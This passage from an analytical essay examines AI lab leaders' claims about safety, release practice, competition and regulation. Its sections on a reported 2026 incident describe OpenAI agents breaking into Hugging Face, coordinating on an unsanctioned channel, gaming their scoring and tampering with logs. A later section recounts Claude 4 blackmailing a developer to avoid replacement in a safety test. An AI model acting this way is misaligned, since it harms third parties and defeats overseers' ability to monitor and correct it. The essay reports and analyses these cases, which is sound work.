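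ChatGPT may be such a case. Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. A critic who commented on that essay thought ChatGPT alone had advanced capabilities as much as $10 billion of investment, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Christiano answered that ordinary training on good examples of dialogue would have worked about as well. He argued that ChatGPT drew so much attention because the public had not realised how good language models already were, and that people would have found out by GPT-4 anyway.

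*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a reply to arguments like Christiano's, calls this kind of reasoning dangerous. It argues that speeding up AI does more harm than it seems to, even when others would soon have done the same work. The two sides disagree partly about how much a delay of a few months matters. It matters little if safety researchers learn mostly from the strongest systems, as Christiano believed, and more if they can make good use of the extra time before those systems exist.

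He opposed building bigger models sooner to study their dangers, and found OpenAI's and Anthropic's arguments for doing so unpersuasive. He also blamed the way OpenAI had released ChatGPT more than the safety research behind it. Anthropic had trained a very similar system earlier and used it for research without publicity.

### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 tested several of these arguments. While OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills, its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that the agents had acted on their own to steal solutions to the test.

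Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concentrates on 7–13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face* repeats the report's figures of more than 70,000 messages and files and about 700 agents that joined the attack.

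Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the report that the agents had a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs.

Altman was right that an AI need not wake up and decide to be evil, since these agents were trying to get a good score. But nobody had asked them to attack another company, so this was misalignment much as safety researchers had described it. Someone could also call it accidental misuse, because OpenAI had been careless with a powerful system. The label affects the remedy, since carelessness calls for stronger barriers around the agents, while misalignment calls for training that makes them less ready to cheat.

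The case supports Christiano's point about capability more clearly, because greater skill made the same fault more harmful. A weaker model might have been just as prone to cheat, but it could not have broken into Hugging Face.

The incident does not show that misalignment now causes more harm than misuse. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents and that METR had documented dozens more across the major AI companies, but a fair comparison would also need to count the harm people do with AI. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, so this was the kind of mistake that people can learn from, as Altman had hoped they would.

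The agents' cooperation also bears on Altman's view that several AGIs would be better than one. A LessWrong commenter had objected that each additional AGI is another chance of disaster. If each of *n* systems independently has a probability *p* of ending humanity, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 1%, that is about 10% for ten systems and 63% for a hundred. Another commenter replied that the systems might police one another, in which case the risks would not be independent. In July 2026 one agent recognised that another was probably doing something malicious and refused to take part, but hundreds of others joined in. They were all OpenAI's agents working on the same test. Rival systems with different aims might have more reason to watch each other.

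## What lab leaders said about their own conduct and about regulation

Loizos and Zeff also asked their guests how OpenAI and Anthropic behaved. Lab leaders can answer such questions better than any outsider, but they also benefit if listeners think their companies are careful, so their answers need checking against documents and what the companies later did. Because the companies often wrote those documents too, an admission in them is stronger evidence than a favorable claim.

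### "Much more slowly than people would like"

In January 2023 Altman said OpenAI would release GPT-4 once it was confident it could do so safely, and that in general it would release technology "much more slowly than people would like".

OpenAI was already holding GPT-4 back when Altman spoke. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's risks, says training ended in August 2022, about five months before the interview and seven months before the public could use the model. OpenAI says it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and refinement before the launch, partly because it feared starting a race in which developers let their safety standards slip.

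The statement was therefore accurate about GPT-4. But it is almost impossible to break as a promise about everything OpenAI would do, because somebody always wants a product sooner. One reader of the *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety* recalled that OpenAI had long forbidden most of the interesting uses of chatbots, which fits Altman's account. Another expected that competition would make such patience very hard to maintain.

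OpenAI says it held back again in September 2026, pausing training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. It says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

### Auditors and red teams

When Loizos asked what had given him the confidence to release OpenAI's existing products, Altman said that the company tried to break its own systems. He said it also used external auditors and red teams, who look for ways a system can fail or be abused, and asked other laboratories and safety organisations to look at its systems.

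The system card confirms much of this for GPT-4. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and worked with more than 50, in fields including chemistry, cybersecurity, law and education. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and the conclusion was that it probably could not yet do so.

The outside effort was fairly small. The Financial Times (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the testers and reported that each tester spent 10 to 40 hours on the model and that most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. At that rate of 10 to 40 hours each, 50 people would have worked 500 to 2,000 hours in total, or at most about one person's working year.

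OpenAI acknowledges other weaknesses in the card. Its testers tended to have higher degrees or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries, which probably influenced the risks they looked for. They tested early versions and forerunners of the model that went on sale. OpenAI's staff ran their own adversarial test of the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before its release. OpenAI describes the safeguards as "limited" and, in some cases, "brittle".

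"Auditors" was a generous word for GPT-4's testers. A financial auditor checks a company against an outside standard and gives an opinion the company cannot rewrite, whereas these testers reported to OpenAI, which decided what to fix and when to launch. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up* compared the process with an outside standard, the risk guidance of a US government agency, but relied on OpenAI's GPT-4 system card for its description of the process. Loizos's question was about ChatGPT, which was already out, and the card doesn't show that ChatGPT had received the same scrutiny.

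OpenAI continued to use external red teamers. Its *GPT-4o System Card* mentions more than 100 of them, and its *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, describes another external campaign.

### Gradual release and Google's answer

Altman argued for gradual release because he thought society needed practice adapting. Schools were already debating ChatGPT and cheating, and he had learned from Covid that society could adapt to massive changes faster than he had expected.

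OpenAI learned from the releases, using ChatGPT data to train GPT-4 to make fewer things up. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points better than the latest GPT-3.5 on one internal measure of this and 29 points better on another. But the GPT-4 System Card warns that false statements can become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful, because users come to trust it. People used to a system may check it less, which is the opposite of the adaptation Altman had in mind.

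Loizos mentioned that Google had told its employees its technology was too imperfect to launch and could harm the company's reputation. Altman said he hoped she would "really hold them to that comment" when Google launched something anyway. He also said that people who predict the end of a giant company forget that it can "make a countermove", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft not to get exclusive rights to OpenAIs models*.

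Google made its countermove 25 days after the interview by announcing a chatbot called Bard. Its promotional example included a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, the sort of embarrassment Google had worried about. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, a week after GPT-4 came out.

Altman had a fair point about Google's consistency, but Google dropped its caution largely because ChatGPT was such a success. A company can release its own systems in small steps and still cause the whole industry to move faster, as OpenAI feared when it held back GPT-4.

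### The Microsoft agreement

Loizos asked whether the pact with Microsoft prevented OpenAI from building its own software and services. Altman said it did not, and that other partnerships were "also fine".

The first answer proved accurate, since OpenAI went on to sell subscriptions and business software under its own name. The second was only partly true, because when Microsoft announced its new investment eleven days later, it described itself as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. The Decoder took Altman to mean that Microsoft would get no exclusive rights to OpenAI's models, which is more than he said in the transcript. It also noted that Microsoft already had exclusive rights to GPT-3.

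The restrictions lasted for years. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement with Microsoft. It said OpenAI "can now serve all its products" through any cloud company and Microsoft's licence "will now be non-exclusive", which implies that neither was true before. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032 and remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and OpenAI's products will normally appear first on Microsoft's cloud.

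Altman had also praised Microsoft for understanding what was at stake with AGI and therefore why the agreement needed "all the weirdness". Some of those unusual terms are now gone, and OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

### Kaplan on Windsurf

In June 2025, Kaplan had to explain Anthropic's decision to cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models. Windsurf, which makes an AI tool for programmers, had complained about the cut that week. News had recently leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Windsurf had less than a week's notice and said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity.

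Zeff asked Kaplan to explain the decision. According to the transcript of TechCrunch's *Anthropic's Jared Kaplan on the Future of AI Agents* (2025), Kaplan first pointed out that Windsurf's users could still reach Claude through their own Anthropic accounts, though he conceded that this might be more complicated. He then said that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to serve customers who would "sustainably be working with us". When Zeff picked up on that phrase, Kaplan answered, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." The transcript wrongly assigns this sentence to Zeff, but The Decoder attributes it to Kaplan, and only someone from Anthropic would call Anthropic "us".

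Windsurf's expected sale to OpenAI explains why Anthropic turned away Windsurf, a willing buyer, while a shortage explains only why it had to turn someone away. Later events support this explanation. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July 2025, another coding company, Cognition, bought Windsurf, and Windsurf got Claude back.

Later that month, Amodei was a guest on the Big Technology Podcast (2025). The host, Alex Kantrowitz, said Amodei had cut Windsurf off on learning of OpenAI's plans, listed this with other recent controversies and asked what had got into him. Amodei replied that he wanted to speak more forcefully as AI grew more powerful. He did not dispute Kantrowitz's description or explain the decision.

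Zeff also wondered whether Cursor, a larger coding company that relied on Claude and was building its own models, might be next. Kaplan expected to work with Cursor "for a long time" and said Anthropic was not trying to compete with its customers. The second claim is hard to take literally, because Anthropic sells Claude Code, which does much the same job as Cursor.

His forecast about Cursor held in 2026, even though SpaceX, which owns the rival Grok models, bought the company. OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's direct access to its models on 12 November, but Anthropic kept supplying it, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). Yet if selling Claude to OpenAI was odd, selling it to the owner of Grok should be too. IDC suspects that Anthropic made an exception because it needs SpaceX's computers. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The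 Pulse* confirms that Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX, and reports that in January 2026 Anthropic had barred the developers of Grok from using Claude. IDC's explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is right, Anthropic decides each case on commercial grounds and has no fixed rule against supplying competitors.

### Agents, Reddit and the blackmail test

Much of the interview was about agents. Kaplan said Anthropic first built Claude as a chatbot because people can get so much done by talking to someone, but that a system that only answers questions is limiting. A programmer writes code, runs it, finds the mistake and fixes it, and Kaplan wanted AI to work the same way. He thought this might matter more than long reasoning, since people rarely stop for an hour to think about what to do next. He encouraged developers to build products that did not quite work yet, because better models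 might make them work within three to six months.

Kaplan was least forthcoming about a lawsuit by Reddit, which had accused Anthropic of copying its site more than 100,000 times after promising to stop. He would not discuss the case, but said that Anthropic obeys robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells automated programs what they may copy, and that training on public data is fair use. When Zeff asked how copying without paying could be fair if Google and OpenAI were paying Reddit tens of millions of dollars, Kaplan repeated that Anthropic obeyed robots.txt.

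Zeff then suggested to Kaplan that Anthropic had become less cautious, citing a safety test in which Claude 4 had blackmailed a developer who was about to replace it with another model. Kaplan said nothing had changed and the blackmail had not happened in the real world. He said staff had invented the scenario as one of thousands in what they called "weird teaming", and had published the results in a 120-page report. He accepted that this openness invited more criticism.

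Kaplan was right that a company that tests or publishes less will look safer than it is. But publishing a fault does not fix it, and his answer did not settle whether Anthropic should have released the model when it did. On that question, he pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy, under which Anthropic tests its models for dangerous abilities and adds safeguards where it finds them. He did not say what the policy had required for Claude 4.

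Zeff last asked Kaplan whether anything competitors had done had confirmed the need for a company like Anthropic. Kaplan gave no example, but said that many rivals wanted to do the right thing and could imitate what Anthropic did first. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". On the Big Technology Podcast, he said Anthropic's policy had helped people inside other companies persuade their leaders to adopt one. Google and OpenAI did adopt similar policies, though that alone does not show that Anthropic's example persuaded them.

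Delaying a model is better evidence of caution than expressing concern. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. He said that no particular security incident had prompted the delay. According to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

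### Rules for what AI may do

In January 2023, Altman said society would have to "set some laws on what an AGI can never do", and that within those broad limits people should be free to choose. One user might want a model that never offends anyone, and another might want one that is "edgier" and more creative. He compared this to free speech, which the law restricts in a few places, though people still have to put up with much that they dislike. He did not want one technology company to write the rules for everyone.

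That May he told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability, and should be able to revoke the licences. Later that month he, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. They said that people around the world should decide democratically on the "bounds and defaults" for AI, and admitted that OpenAI did not yet know how to arrange this. They wanted no licences or audits for systems well below superintelligence, according to AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power*. Both proposals would strictly control the most powerful systems and leave the rest free of such controls.

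When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he agreed with Senator Ted Cruz that it would be disastrous for the United States to require government approval before companies could release AI, which is how Cruz described the European approach. He asked for a light federal framework instead of separate rules in each state. Licensing developers is not quite the same as approving every release, so he could hold both views, but he had gone from proposing a strong new regulator in 2023 to mostly warning against one.

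Anthropic took the opposite position on state laws. On the morning of Kaplan's interview, the New York Times published an article by Amodei against a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Kaplan defended Amodei's position with the example of a self-driving car that a company has tested in Arizona. He said Michigan might reasonably worry about how the car handles snow, and should be able to make its own rules. He said he was no policy expert, but thought governments could reasonably require developers to disclose which risks they had considered, how they had tested for them and what safeguards they had.

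### Limits on how capable AI may become

By the summer of 2026, Altman was again asking for stronger rules. He, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, each published detailed proposals within about five weeks, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called their prescriptions "remarkably similar". At the end of July, Altman said he had discussed the "need" for a slowdown, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By then, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for an international system that could slow development. In September, Altman asked the UN Security Council for shared standards.

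He and Brockman went further on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing a limit.

This differs from the limit on ability that Altman described in 2023. A law on what an AI may never do is useful only if the AI can be relied on to obey it, while a limit on ability is meant for the case where nobody can be sure of that. Part of the older idea remains, since Constantin reports that OpenAI still wants society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

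OpenAI suggests measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Perplexity is the exponential of the pretraining loss, so it misses the gains from reinforcement learning too. A limit based on perplexity alone would have treated GPT-4o and the far more capable o3 as equals. According to Constantin, OpenAI would also tie the first threshold to how well people can monitor a model's behaviour.

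The proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respect it and what would happen to one that did not. Downes (2026), in a commentary also called *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because a rule that stops a company until it has proved its safeguards could greatly restrict it even if the limit later rises. But that depends on who judges the proof, and Downes would be right if each laboratory judged its own.

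### Whether OpenAI's messages conflict

Landymore finds it comical that the head of one of the largest AI labs worries about the speed of AI as if nobody could do anything about it. OpenAI replies that a cautious lab that slows down alone will fall behind, so the same rules have to apply to every lab. Its pause in September suggests that it can slow down alone for a while, but that doing so is expensive.

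A broader complaint is that OpenAI tells each audience what it wants to hear: investors that AI will transform the economy, the public that OpenAI is careful, and governments that they should regulate, but not yet. Much of what it tells them is compatible. Someone can believe that a technology is both immensely valuable and very dangerous, and Altman said both in a single answer in January 2023. A company may also change its mind. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* contrasts the company's more recent position with its talk of full automation in October 2025, and leaves open whether the reasons for the change were technical or social.

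OpenAI's lobbying is harder to reconcile with its proposals. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) covers the reaction to policy ideas the company published in April 2026. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, called the document a real improvement on earlier ones and liked its suggestions on audits and incident reports. But he pointed to Leading the Future, a political action committee that lobbies for policies the AI industry favours. Brockman is one of its major donors, and seven months later he put his name to the proposal for limits on AI.

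Brockman could consistently want international limits on superintelligence and oppose American bills that he thinks are badly written. Altman has said that he and Brockman differ on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), so their joint proposal may be a compromise. A bill that gave a regulator the power to enforce such limits would show how firmly they hold to the proposal, because Brockman and the committee he funds would have to support or oppose the bill.
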